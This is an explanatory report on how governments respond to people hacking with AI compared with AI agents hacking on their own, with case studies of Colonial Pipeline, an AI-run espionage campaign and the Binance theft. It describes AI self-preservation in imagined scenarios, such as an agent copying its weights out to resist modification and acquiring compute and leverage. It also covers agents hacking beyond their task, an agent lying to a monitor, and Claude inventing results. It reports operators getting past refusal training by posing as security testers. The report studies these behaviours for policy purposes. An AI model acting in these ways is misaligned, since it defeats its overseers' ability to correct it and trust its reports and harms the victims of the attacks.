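# Hacking and the loss of human control: responding to people with AI tools and to AI agents acting on their own

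## Two threat models: people who use AI to hack, and AI systems that hack on their own

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, take over or disable computers, or to copy the data on them, without the owner's permission. For decades people planned these attacks and did most of the work themselves, using software as a tool. Since 2025 AI systems have done a growing share of that work, and in the summer of 2026 several AI models broke into the computers of real companies that nobody had meant them to attack. Governments know a good deal about how to name human hackers, threaten them, pursue them and cut off their money. They know much less about how to deal with an attacker that is itself software, and that may be the product of a domestic company whose services the government uses every day. People who hack with AI and AI systems that hack on their own use the same techniques, but the two threats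 differ in who chooses the aim. That difference affects whom a state can blame, who can stop the attack, and who has a reason to try.

### How a cyberattack proceeds

Security specialists call the sequence of steps in an attack the "kill chain". In the first step, reconnaissance, the attackers find out what software the target runs, who works there and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. Then they get in, often with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a known flaw that nobody has fixed. The first machine they reach is seldom the one they want, so they look for more passwords, move from machine to machine and try to gain administrator rights. Along the way they set up persistence, meaning ways back in that survive a restart or a changed password. Finally, they copy the data, lock the files for ransom, move the money or shut down the equipment.

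The need for skilled labour has long limited cyberattacks. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, says that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, and gives this as one reason cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that tailored attacks were too expensive to use on everyone, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used the same crude attack on thousands.

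An attempt is worth making when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the gain from a success and *c* the cost of trying. Suppose an expert's attempt costs $50,000 and works one time in five, so that only targets worth more than $250,000 justify the cost. If an AI agent makes the attempt for $20 and succeeds one time in a hundred, any target worth more than $2,000 is enough. The agent in this example is a much worse hacker than the expert but threatens far more people. Small clinics and town councils that were not worth an expert's attempt become worth attacking, as do neglected devices and half-forgotten web services inside larger organisations. Zhuo and colleagues warn that an intruder can move from these to more sensitive systems.

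PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains that an AI agent is a large language model with a set of instructions and access to tools such as web search. How much of an attack these agents can handle has changed quickly. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, records a July 2025 roundtable at which about fifty experts broadly agreed that attackers were adopting AI only gradually. Criminals kept to phishing and stolen passwords because those were still profitable. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, still held that AI helped at many steps but could not reliably run a long attack without people. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, agents lost track of what they had done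 and failed to recover from simple errors. That judgement was out of date about five months later. AI systems now find targets and flaws, write the attack code and, in some cases, break in and continue the attack without a person approving the steps.

### From hacking to loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds its framework on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". An emergency response can still help if regaining control is extremely costly but possible. If regaining control is impossible, the outcome is permanent, though it may fall short of extinction. A chatbot that gets around one of its safety rules is a much less serious problem.

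Hacking matters here because nearly everything an AI system would need to run without its developer's consent is on password-protected computers. Stolen access can provide compute, meaning the chips and data-centre time on which the system runs, and money to rent more. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent inside a laboratory's research network starts acting to preserve itself after a routine update to its reward function. An upcoming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks, the agent files requests for compute that look legitimate. It uses stolen credentials to copy its model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, to outside cloud servers. By the time researchers notice the unusual compute use and try to isolate the system, several copies are running elsewhere. Money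 from cryptocurrency accounts pays for more compute. The accounts were first funded with bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer for reports of security flaws.

At that point the agent has used its access to persist on outside hardware. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, describes this position as having "no one to turn you off". The agent either pays its own bills or runs at the expense of people who do not know it is there. More compute also allows more copies and longer reasoning, which make the next theft easier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as unauthorised resource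 acquisition, the first step in this route.

Persistence gives an attacker leverage, because whoever controls enough machines can disrupt electricity, water, transport or banking, or threaten to. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a faulty software update from a single security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, though nobody intended harm. An attacker can also gain leverage over people by paying them or by blackmailing them with stolen correspondence. Bollinger and colleagues describe how an AI agent could gain leverage without a break-in. In their second imagined case, a defence ministry gives an agent authority over military supplies, and within six months the supply chain depends so heavily on the agent's choices that officers can hardly override it without disrupting operations.

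Any step of this route may fail. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that a takeover is unlikely soon, because the strongest models need massive data centres and very few places could host them. That is a strong objection to the idea of copies spreading over hijacked office computers. It is a weaker objection to a variant that Bollinger and colleagues describe, in which the agent leaves the weights where they are and buys access to commercial models from several providers under pseudonyms. But those providers can cut the agent off once they recognise it, so it is less free than the one Aguirre describes. The events of 2026 support the early steps of the route much better than the later ones. In June of that year, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of an agent completing the whole route.

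The route can end with no one in control or with a few people in control. *The International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" to mean the first outcome, but it also describes how a few people might gain control. They could tamper with a model during its development to give it hidden objectives, and some researchers fear that an individual or small group could gain covert influence over very capable systems this way. Nobody has established that this would work in practice. A group could also direct its agents through the steps above and keep the compute, money and leverage for itself.

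Whether that second outcome counts as a loss of control depends on whose control is at issue. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It treats control as relative, so one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it. On this definition, everybody outside the ruling few has lost control. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption may be enough. For example, if agents wrecked the payment system, no human or AI would be in control of it.

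A government has more ways to respond to a small group using AI than to an AI system acting on its own, because the group has addresses, bank accounts and members who might defect, and the state can negotiate with it. But the first threat can turn into the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that loss of control could follow from people's deliberate decision to release highly autonomous systems. For example, a gang that launches an agent to earn money may be unable to call it back.

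### Who sets the aim, who can stop it, who gains

In an AI-enabled attack, AI does part or most of the work, but people are the principal actor, meaning the party whose decisions set the aim. They can call the operation off, and they receive the proceeds. In the other threat model, the principal actor is an autonomous AI agent, a system that plans and takes many steps with tools without a person approving each one. The agent's own choices make a given computer a target. Its developer may be unable to stop it, and possibly nobody gains from the attack. In the escape that Bollinger and colleagues imagine, the harm is a by-product of the agent gathering resources. They use words like "intent" for such a system as a working vocabulary for analysts and do not claim that it has a mind.

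Many cases fall between these two threat models. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and the assistant chose to do it by hacking.

| Case | Who sets the aim of the attack | Who can stop it | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals have an AI tool write deceptive emails | The criminals | The criminals; the AI company, by closing their account | The criminals |
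| An assistant hacks to book a class (Axios) | The assistant, in pursuit of its user's wish | The user, if he notices in time | The user |
| A ministry's supply agent departs from its commanders' intent (Bollinger and colleagues, imagined) | The agent, within a task the ministry set | The ministry, at the price of disrupted supplies | Perhaps an adversary, by luck |
| An escaped agent runs on outside servers (Bollinger and colleagues, imagined) | The agent | Whoever supplies its compute and money, once they find it | Possibly no one |

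The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends asking whether any policy proposal treats humans, human–AI systems or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. The answer depends on which of three views of AI one holds. In what the federation calls the "mirage" view, AI is mostly hype and humans are the only actors that matter. In the "normal technology" view, the relevant actors are people together with the institutions that build AI into their work. In the "autonomous power" view, a sufficiently capable system may become an actor in its own right. The federation also uses a rule of thumb from security analysis, threat = intent × capability. Capability can rise under all of these views except perhaps the first. The disagreement is mainly about intent, including whether software can have anything that plays that role.

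The argument that AI systems could hack on their own relies on what researchers call convergent instrumental goals. Systems with very different objectives may adopt the same intermediate steps, because more resources and continued operation help with almost any objective. An agent with no hostility towards people could therefore resist shutdown simply because its task is unfinished. In controlled experiments, models have manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation and resisted being switched off. The federation reports that critics object that many of these experiments used artificial settings and explicit prompts that invited such behaviour. Showing that a model can do something under special conditions does not establish that it tends to do it unprompted.

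The break-ins of summer 2026 took place on real networks, which weakens the complaint about artificial settings but does not settle the matter of intent. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) uses "going rogue" to mean taking action beyond the assigned task, and the term fits in that sense. But Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside badly secured test environments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face case negligence. Both may well be right about the cause, but the case can still be placed near the autonomous end of the range because no person picked Hugging Face as a target. Negligence will matter most to a court assigning fault, while people trying to stop an attack in progress need to know whether they can reach someone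 able to call it off.

### Why human attackers are easier to model

Bollinger and colleagues observe that the standard frameworks for profiling attackers assume human motives, timescales and limits of thought and organisation. They say that an autonomous agent violates all of these assumptions. However, some of the assumptions fail more completely than others.

The first difference between the two threats is motive. Defenders have a better idea of where to look if they know an attacker is a criminal who wants money or a spy who wants secrets. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable remarked that rational attackers do not build new tools while the old ones work, which makes their next move fairly predictable. An AI agent's aims depend on its training and rewards, but outsiders may be unable to see either, and the aims can surprise even the agent's developer.

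The threat of punishment does almost nothing to deter AI systems that hack on their own. States discourage attacks in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, through prison, sanctions or retaliation. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, and so not worth trying. Punishment depends on attribution, which means finding out, and stating, who was behind an attack. *AI Integrity* (2026) sets out what different attackers face if caught. A state risks diplomatic damage and perhaps sanctions, an insider risks prosecution, and a terrorist group risks military retaliation as well. A misaligned AI system, one whose goals depart from those its developers intended, risks retraining, modification or decommissioning. The developer can use these measures only while it still controls the system. They may also backfire. In the escape that Bollinger and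 colleagues imagine, the agent starts copying itself because it faces modification. Denial works better against such systems because it does not depend on the attacker fearing punishment.

Labour no longer limits attackers in either threat model, whether the attacker is a gang using AI agents or an AI agent acting on its own. The scarce input is now compute, which costs money and leaves billing records.

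Territory is a more mixed case. A human hacker lives under some government and may one day travel to a country that will arrest him. Software isn't tied to one place. Thickstun told Ortutay that defenders could shut down a self-copying model in one place, only for it to reappear in Russia, where they could not reach it. But the model still has to run on servers, and a state can seize those within its territory.

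Attribution works differently for AI agents. An agent has no associates or ideology to trace, but it does have origins in the laboratory that built it, its training and the deployment that allowed it to act. Bollinger and colleagues expect investigators to be able to trace those origins early on, but to lose the trail as the agent acquires its own infrastructure. Everybody knows who an agent like the ministry's supply system belongs to, and the difficulty is noticing that anything has gone wrong.

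Human attackers can be hard to model too. The Federation of American Scientists points out that states hide behind contractors, criminal proxies and volunteers, and it warns analysts against assuming a small set of rational, unitary adversaries. Human attackers are easier to model than AI agents in that governments have decades of past cases and threats that work against people, but many attackers still go unidentified or unpunished.

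Analysts can also look for the traces an AI agent leaves when it uses the things it needs, which include compute, a network connection and usually some way to pay. Advanced reasoning runs through a small number of cloud companies, and Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to those companies the most reliable place to look. The experts they interviewed also suggested watching for work far more thorough than the task requires, and for great technical skill used for trivial ends. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has shown that such evidence can be collected. It searched more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot conversations and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026.

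Researchers can also put a model in the same situation a thousand times, which no profiler can do with a criminal. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) contains scenarios for this purpose. In one, an agent has to process a dataset of several gigabytes on a machine that is running out of memory, while another program is using up the machine's resources. Researchers look at whether the agent kills the other program and then gives the monitoring system a false excuse. Tests like these could measure an agent's tendency to act this way, so that researchers would not have to guess at its motive. However, models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. On balance, the reply shows that AI agents can be studied, though it does not give a government anyone to threaten.

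### Who bears the loss and who acts

People may know how an attacker behaves and still not act on that knowledge. The political economy of mobilisation concerns how costs, benefits, blame and power determine who acts against a threat and who resists acting. Its simplest element is the externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others.

A hypothetical company runs the payroll for several hundred small employers. Each year it faces a one in ten chance of a serious break-in, which would cost the company $500,000 and its clients and their staff $5 million. Better security would remove the risk for $200,000 a year. The company declines because its own expected saving is only $50,000 a year, although the expected saving for everyone, including the company, is $550,000. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable described the same pattern across the industry, in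 which individual firms pay for security while the benefits spread widely. Several argued that security has improved where the law makes firms liable, or where insurers and government buyers set conditions.

An AI developer deciding how tightly to seal a test environment is in the payroll company's position, with more money at stake and less certainty over who is liable. The two threat models differ most sharply in the incentives to stop an attack. When a foreign gang attacks, its victims, their insurers, the police and the intelligence services all want it stopped, and the gang has no lobbyists. When the attacker is an agent from a domestic developer, that company knows the system best and may be the only one able to shut it down, but it faces lawsuits and lost revenue if it admits the problem and does so. The government may depend on the company's models. It also depends on the company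 to explain what has happened because, as the roundtable's participants noted, a few private firms have the expertise, while responsibility for handling a crisis falls largely on public bodies that lack staff and money.

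## The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021: how a human attacker mobilised a country

In May 2021 a criminal gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, the company that carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast of the United States. The gang worked without AI and used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. Within nine months the American government had recovered part of the ransom and issued the first binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines, and Russia had arrested a man whom Washington held responsible. The case is a good baseline for what a state can do against human attackers, because almost nobody in the United States had a reason to protect them.

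### A precaution that emptied petrol stations

The Colonial Pipeline Company moves about 100 million gallons of fuel a day through 5,500 miles of pipe between the Gulf Coast and New York Harbor. The attackers entered its office network through a remote-access account that the company no longer meant to use. The account required a password but no second proof of identity, according to the hearing record in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). The attackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and then locked the computers.

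Joseph Blount, then Colonial's chief executive, described what followed in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May, an employee found the ransom note. A control-room supervisor ordered a shutdown, which staff began at about 5:55, and the whole system was closed by 6:10.

The gang had locked only office computers. A month later investigators had no evidence that it had reached the separate network that runs the pipeline, but on the morning of the attack nobody at Colonial could know whether it had. Blount told the senators that even a one per cent chance of an intruder in the control network justified the shutdown. The fuel shortage therefore came from the company's uncertainty about how far the gang had got. An attacker that defenders understand less well could cause a longer shutdown without being more skilful.

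Colonial ran a few sections by hand, which it could do only because some older staff remembered how. It began restarting the system on the evening of 12 May. Nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel, and prices rose. Blount spoke of people fighting in queues and filling rubbish bags with petrol.

*The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort* (2021) lists nine federal departments and agencies in the White House's response group. Much of their work was suspending rules. Tanker drivers could work longer hours, suppliers could sell petrol that evaporates more easily than clean-air rules allow, and Colonial could use staff who lacked the usual qualifications. President Biden then let foreign-flagged ships carry fuel from the Gulf. In *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident* (2021), he estimated that the government's measures had delivered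 enough fuel for more than five million vehicles. These measures exposed the public to somewhat dirtier air and more tired drivers, on top of the higher prices.

Blount said it helped to deal with all these agencies through the Department of Energy, and he recommended a single point of contact for future attacks. The government also had a political reason to hurry. PBS's *Biden addresses Colonial Pipeline cyberattack* reported that officials knew queues and rising prices could endanger the president's agenda and his party's control of Congress. A quiet theft of data would have put much less pressure on them.

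### The ransom, the name and the money

On the evening of 7 May Colonial decided to negotiate, and the next day it paid 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, advise victims not to pay, because ransoms reward the gangs and encourage more attacks. Paying therefore creates an externality. It gave Colonial and the drivers who depended on it a chance of a faster restart, but it also made ransomware more profitable, which put other potential victims at greater risk. Blount called the decryption key useful but imperfect. The company had good backups, but checking them took days, and a month after the attack it was only just bringing seven finance systems back.

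The FBI (2021) publicly identified the ransomware as DarkSide's on 10 May. It could do so quickly because its team in California already specialised in the group. DarkSide supplied software to affiliates, who carried out the break-ins and shared the proceeds with it. Knowing the gang's name let Colonial's advisers check it against the American sanctions list before paying, other companies search their networks for its traces, and diplomats raise it with Moscow. In a message reproduced in The Record's *Biden* (2021), DarkSide said that it had no political aim and only wanted money.

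Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger, so investigators could follow the ransom from one address to the next. On 7 June the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 bitcoins from an address for which the FBI held the private key, the equivalent of a password. That was 85 per cent of the bitcoins paid. They were worth $2.3 million, about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had fallen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that, according to the tracing firm Elliptic, the affiliate's share of the ransom was also exactly 85 per cent. The other 15 per cent would have gone to DarkSide.

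The department thanked Colonial for calling the FBI quickly. The company and the government needed each other, because Colonial wanted its systems and money back and the investigators wanted its evidence. The senators who questioned Blount the next day mostly treated him as a victim. "You are not the bad guy here," Ron Johnson told him. But several also asked why such an important company had been so easy to break into.

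### Why the old account was still open

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, and his colleague Tyler Moore helped to found the economics of information security. In 2006 they argued that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad technical design does, especially when those who guard a system don't bear the losses when it fails. In one of their examples, American banks had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could more easily leave the customer with the loss. British banks still suffered more fraud, because staff who could dismiss complaints grew careless.

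Much of the loss from an attack on Colonial could fall on others, as with the British banks and the payroll company in the earlier example. Colonial sells transport and does not own the fuel or the petrol stations, so a driver in Georgia has no contract with it and no say in how it protects its computers. Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether any of the company's cost-benefit analyses had counted the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy. Blount answered, "I would not say that we approached it that way."

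Senator Josh Hawley noted that Colonial had paid its owners $670 million in 2018, more than its net income for the year. Over five years it had invested just over $200 million in all its computer systems, about $40 million a year, and security was only part of that. The company could clearly have afforded more, but it is less certain that more money would have closed the old account. Blount said that the board had never refused a request for security funds, and that testers who tried to break into the network had not found the account. A second login step costs little, but the account didn't have one because no one knew the account existed.

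Incentives still affect how hard a firm looks for such things. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipelines as well as airports, had offered Colonial a voluntary security review. The company postponed it, citing the pandemic and a move to new offices. Blount described the review as a questionnaire and doubted that it would have found the account. He may be right, but Colonial faced no penalty for postponing it, and the millions of people who would have wanted it done had no say in the decision.

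Moore's later work stresses a second obstacle, poor information. Firms tend to keep break-ins quiet to protect their reputations, so other firms and insurers cannot judge how common attacks are or what they cost. Even a firm that wants to spend the right amount on security then has little information to base its decision on. CISA had a similar complaint about Colonial. Its acting director told the committee he did not think the company would have contacted the agency if the FBI had not done so. Blount disputed this and said the company would have called.

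### Binding rules within three weeks

On 13 May a reporter asked Biden how he would hold companies to account for their security, and he replied that he could not dictate security measures to private firms. TSA had long had authority over pipeline security, but compliance with its guidelines had been largely voluntary, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained. But on 27 May the agency announced a directive that the National Security Archive (2021) describes as the first set of national cybersecurity requirements for pipelines.

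TSA could move this fast because it already had the legal power. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, the agency relied on emergency powers that Congress had granted in 2001, rather than a 2007 pipeline security law that would have required public consultation. The 2001 statute, quoted in *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D*, lets TSA act without notice, comment or the cost-benefit analysis that an executive order would otherwise require. In *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), TSA cited the Colonial attack as its reason for using the emergency procedure.

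The first directive required fairly little of critical pipeline owners, who had to report incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with TSA's recommendations. The reporting duty addressed the shortage of information that Moore describes, but the directive did not require companies to add a second login step. A second directive in July went further by requiring specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of each company's network design.

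Pipeline owners bore the direct cost of these rules, and a month after the shutdown Colonial could hardly oppose them. Blount told the senators that the company already complied and that regulation could be healthy. Johnson was more sceptical. He expected government standards to go out of date and did not want to penalise firms for being victims of crime. He preferred private certification, with audits every six months and insurance premiums that depended on the results. This could give firms a reason to improve, but insurers set premiums by the losses they have to cover. Unless the pipeline's owner is liable for drivers' losses, premiums will leave those losses out, as Colonial's own analyses did.

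### Pressure on Russia, and what it achieved

American police could not arrest the gang in Russia. According to The Record, US officials had long asked Russia, without success, to arrest its hackers, and had caught some only when they travelled abroad. Biden said on 13 May that the criminals lived in Russia but that the FBI did not believe the Russian government was involved. He could therefore demand police action from Moscow without accusing it of the attack. His press secretary said that "responsible states do not harbor ransomware criminals" (Fortune, 2021).

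Biden met President Putin in Geneva on 16 June. CyberScoop (2021) reported that Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure, from energy to water, that should be off limits, and that the two agreed to have experts from both governments follow up on particular attacks. Biden also asked Putin to imagine criminals in Florida or Maine attacking the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and reminded him that the United States had significant cyber capabilities. This was deterrence by punishment, aimed at the government that could reach the gang. S&P Global (2021) reported that Putin denied any Russian government involvement.

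On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had arrested 14 people whom it accused of working for REvil, another ransomware group. A senior American official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022) that one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. The official credited the arrests to diplomacy and to information the United States had shared. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that many experts thought Russia had made the arrests to ease tensions over the troops it had massed on Ukraine's border, but the official denied any connection. Both motives may have played a part. The cooperation was brief. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and a Russian security official quoted by Interfax (2025) said the White House left the joint working group in March.

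Only eight of the 14 suspects had reached court by June 2025, charged with illegal financial transactions, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). Four received sentences of up to six and a half years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025 for trafficking in stolen payment data, but were released immediately because they had already spent long enough in detention. Their case did not concern REvil's ransomware attacks. The United States had found the man it blamed, and Russia had arrested him, but the United States could not make Russia try him for the attack.

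Ransomware attacks continued despite the national response. DarkSide announced its "retirement" soon after the Colonial attack, citing its financial success and pressure from American law enforcement, according to Kramer Levin's *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*. Within weeks, other ransomware had shut nine American beef plants owned by JBS, and REvil had used the software firm Kaseya to reach thousands of companies. In February 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare disrupted medical payments across the United States, and its parent company paid a $22 million ransom.

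Arrests continued one at a time. Police in Rome caught Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who had helped with dozens of attacks on American targets that caused over $9 million in losses. A US court later sentenced him to 81 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking U.S. Companies*. His case shows that hackers can be punished if they leave a country that protects them, but it does little to deter those who stay. Affiliates whose supplier closes can also look for another.

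### When the public wants retaliation

Biden told a reporter that he did not rule out a retaliatory cyberattack on the gang. Political scientists have tested support for such a response by showing randomly chosen groups of people different versions of an attack and comparing their answers.

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed realistic television news reports to people in the United States, Britain and Israel. In the main experiment, the researchers assigned 1,848 participants to one of four reports or to a control group that saw none. In one report, a cyberattack derailed a train and killed seven passengers. In another, hackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The other two reports described the same outcomes from conventional terrorism. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, their support for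 missile strikes and cyberattacks on the attacker's military and civilian targets.

Support for retaliation was about 0.4 points lower after the non-lethal cyberattack than after the deadly conventional attack. For comparison, support rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with each point to the right on a seven-point political scale. When the cyberattack killed people, support was as high as after conventional terrorism. Anger, rather than anxiety or a sense of threat, explained much of the effect of seeing an attack. But British and Israeli participants accounted for most of the difference between the attacks, and the American sample showed none, so the experiment is weak evidence that Americans would have demanded more after Colonial if someone had died.

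Unexpectedly, people in the control group, who had seen no report, supported retaliation as strongly as those who had watched a report of a deadly attack. A follow-up with 737 people indicated that the control group had imagined an attack with many casualties. Ryan Shandler similarly says in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that a lack of information frightens people and that what they imagine is much worse than the reality, so he wants governments to be more open about attacks.

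Support for retaliation also depends on how certain it is who carried out the attack. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to attacks that differed in several respects, including how sure investigators were of the culprit. When investigators were less sure, respondents were less willing to support economic, diplomatic or military retaliation. Uncertainty reduced support for retaliation more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival, because people fell back on their existing views of the country. Their party allegiance also affected their answers. Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty*, argue that support for retaliation depends more on an attack's covertness, meaning how certain the attribution is and when it is made, than on the method or the damage.

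An earlier experiment by Jardine and Porter, *Pick Your Poison*, found that doubt about who carried out an attack reduces support for the more severe kinds of retaliation, which weakens deterrence but also limits escalation. There was little such doubt in the Colonial case, since the FBI named the ransomware within three days and the gang confirmed its motive. Yet the attack killed nobody and the White House cleared the Russian government of involvement, so Biden could choose diplomacy without appearing to ignore an act of war.

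Neither Shandler and colleagues nor Jardine, Porter and Shandler tested an AI attacker. The attacker was not yet identified in the first experiment, and the suspects in the second were countries. Their findings on certainty about who attacked may not apply to an autonomous agent. Investigators could be certain which company's model carried out an attack, and the public would still have no foreign military target to strike.

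The public would presumably still be angry. Shandler and colleagues draw on research showing that people who cannot identify an attacker may direct their anger at groups that merely resemble the likely culprit. Mukherjee, Ben Israel and Canetti, in *Exposure to indirect terrorism and support for violence*, argue that cyber-mediated terrorism can also turn people against their own elected politicians. After an attack by a domestic company's AI, the public might blame the company, the government that relied on it or a foreign rival, and who came under pressure to act would depend on whom they blamed.

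## Two attacks by people using AI: the 2025 espionage campaign and the 2026 Binance theft

In two of the best-documented attacks that involved AI, people still chose the targets. In 2025 a group that the AI company Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's model, Claude, to do most of the work of spying on about 30 organisations. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, with some help from one of Binance's internal AI tools. The FBI blamed North Korea. Governments could accuse a foreign state of each attack, which they could not do if an AI agent had acted on its own, but an accusation alone does not stop spying or recover stolen money.

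### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company noticed in mid-September 2025. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers had broken into a handful of them.

The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. The group's operators built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of the model, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, but the operators got round this training by posing as employees of security firms and telling Claude it was helping to test defences.

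People chose the targets. Claude then mapped a target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen passwords to move further into a network and made the final choice of which data to take. Claude worked alone between these decisions. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, it spent two to six hours going through a victim's database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work across the campaign.

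An operator who spends ten minutes on a four-hour run could in principle supervise 24 runs at once. The real number would be lower, because Claude made mistakes that someone had to catch. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

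The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It also improved its tools for spotting cyberattacks. The closures may not have ended the spying, because evidence suggested that the group had passed its access to some networks to other teams.

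Outsiders have been unable to check much of this because Anthropic did not identify the victims or publish technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that other defenders could have searched for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised that omission at the time and thought existing defences would probably catch the publicly available tools the group used. Anthropic had acknowledged in its report that the tools were mostly ordinary, but considered this a reason for more concern because less skilled groups can more easily copy an attack that needs no special software.

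The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is harder to check. Anthropic based it partly on the speed of the group's requests, which ran at several operations per second for sustained periods. This is good evidence that no person was typing each command, but it does not establish what share of the work Claude did. Ordinary scanning programs are also fast, and the share depends on how one counts the work.

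The broader claim is plausible, though, because models had improved sharply that year. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites the security firm Irregular, which found that leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking problems until mid-2025 but succeeded 60 per cent of the time by late autumn. The article suggests that a state may have been using the campaign to test autonomous methods piece by piece.

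### Five months of preparation at Binance

The Binance thieves put far more human effort into deception. Binance published its findings five days after the theft, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, traces the attack back to June. An engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets, which hold and move its currency, downloaded a programming tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but by then the attackers had learned what his job was and whom he worked with.

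In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, received a message from someone claiming to work for a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.

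The attackers struck on 29 October. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then turned to bitcoin and other currencies. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had arranged permissions that did not depend on the normal withdrawal process. Their last transfer went through nearly four hours after the first.

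Binance replaced its customers' coins from company funds, according to The New Indian Express' *FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion* (2026). Binance bore the direct loss, so it had a strong reason to help investigators, whereas Colonial Pipeline's shutdown mostly hurt drivers it had no contract with. American officials say that North Korea spends stolen cryptocurrency on its weapons programmes, so the theft also harms other people.

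In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security firm Cybore, pointed out that employees who suspect a job interview has infected their work computer have a conflict of interest, because reporting it means admitting they looked for another job. Segal did not know whether this had happened at Binance. He recommended that companies promise in advance not to punish employees for such reports, which would cost them almost nothing.

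### How much AI mattered in the theft

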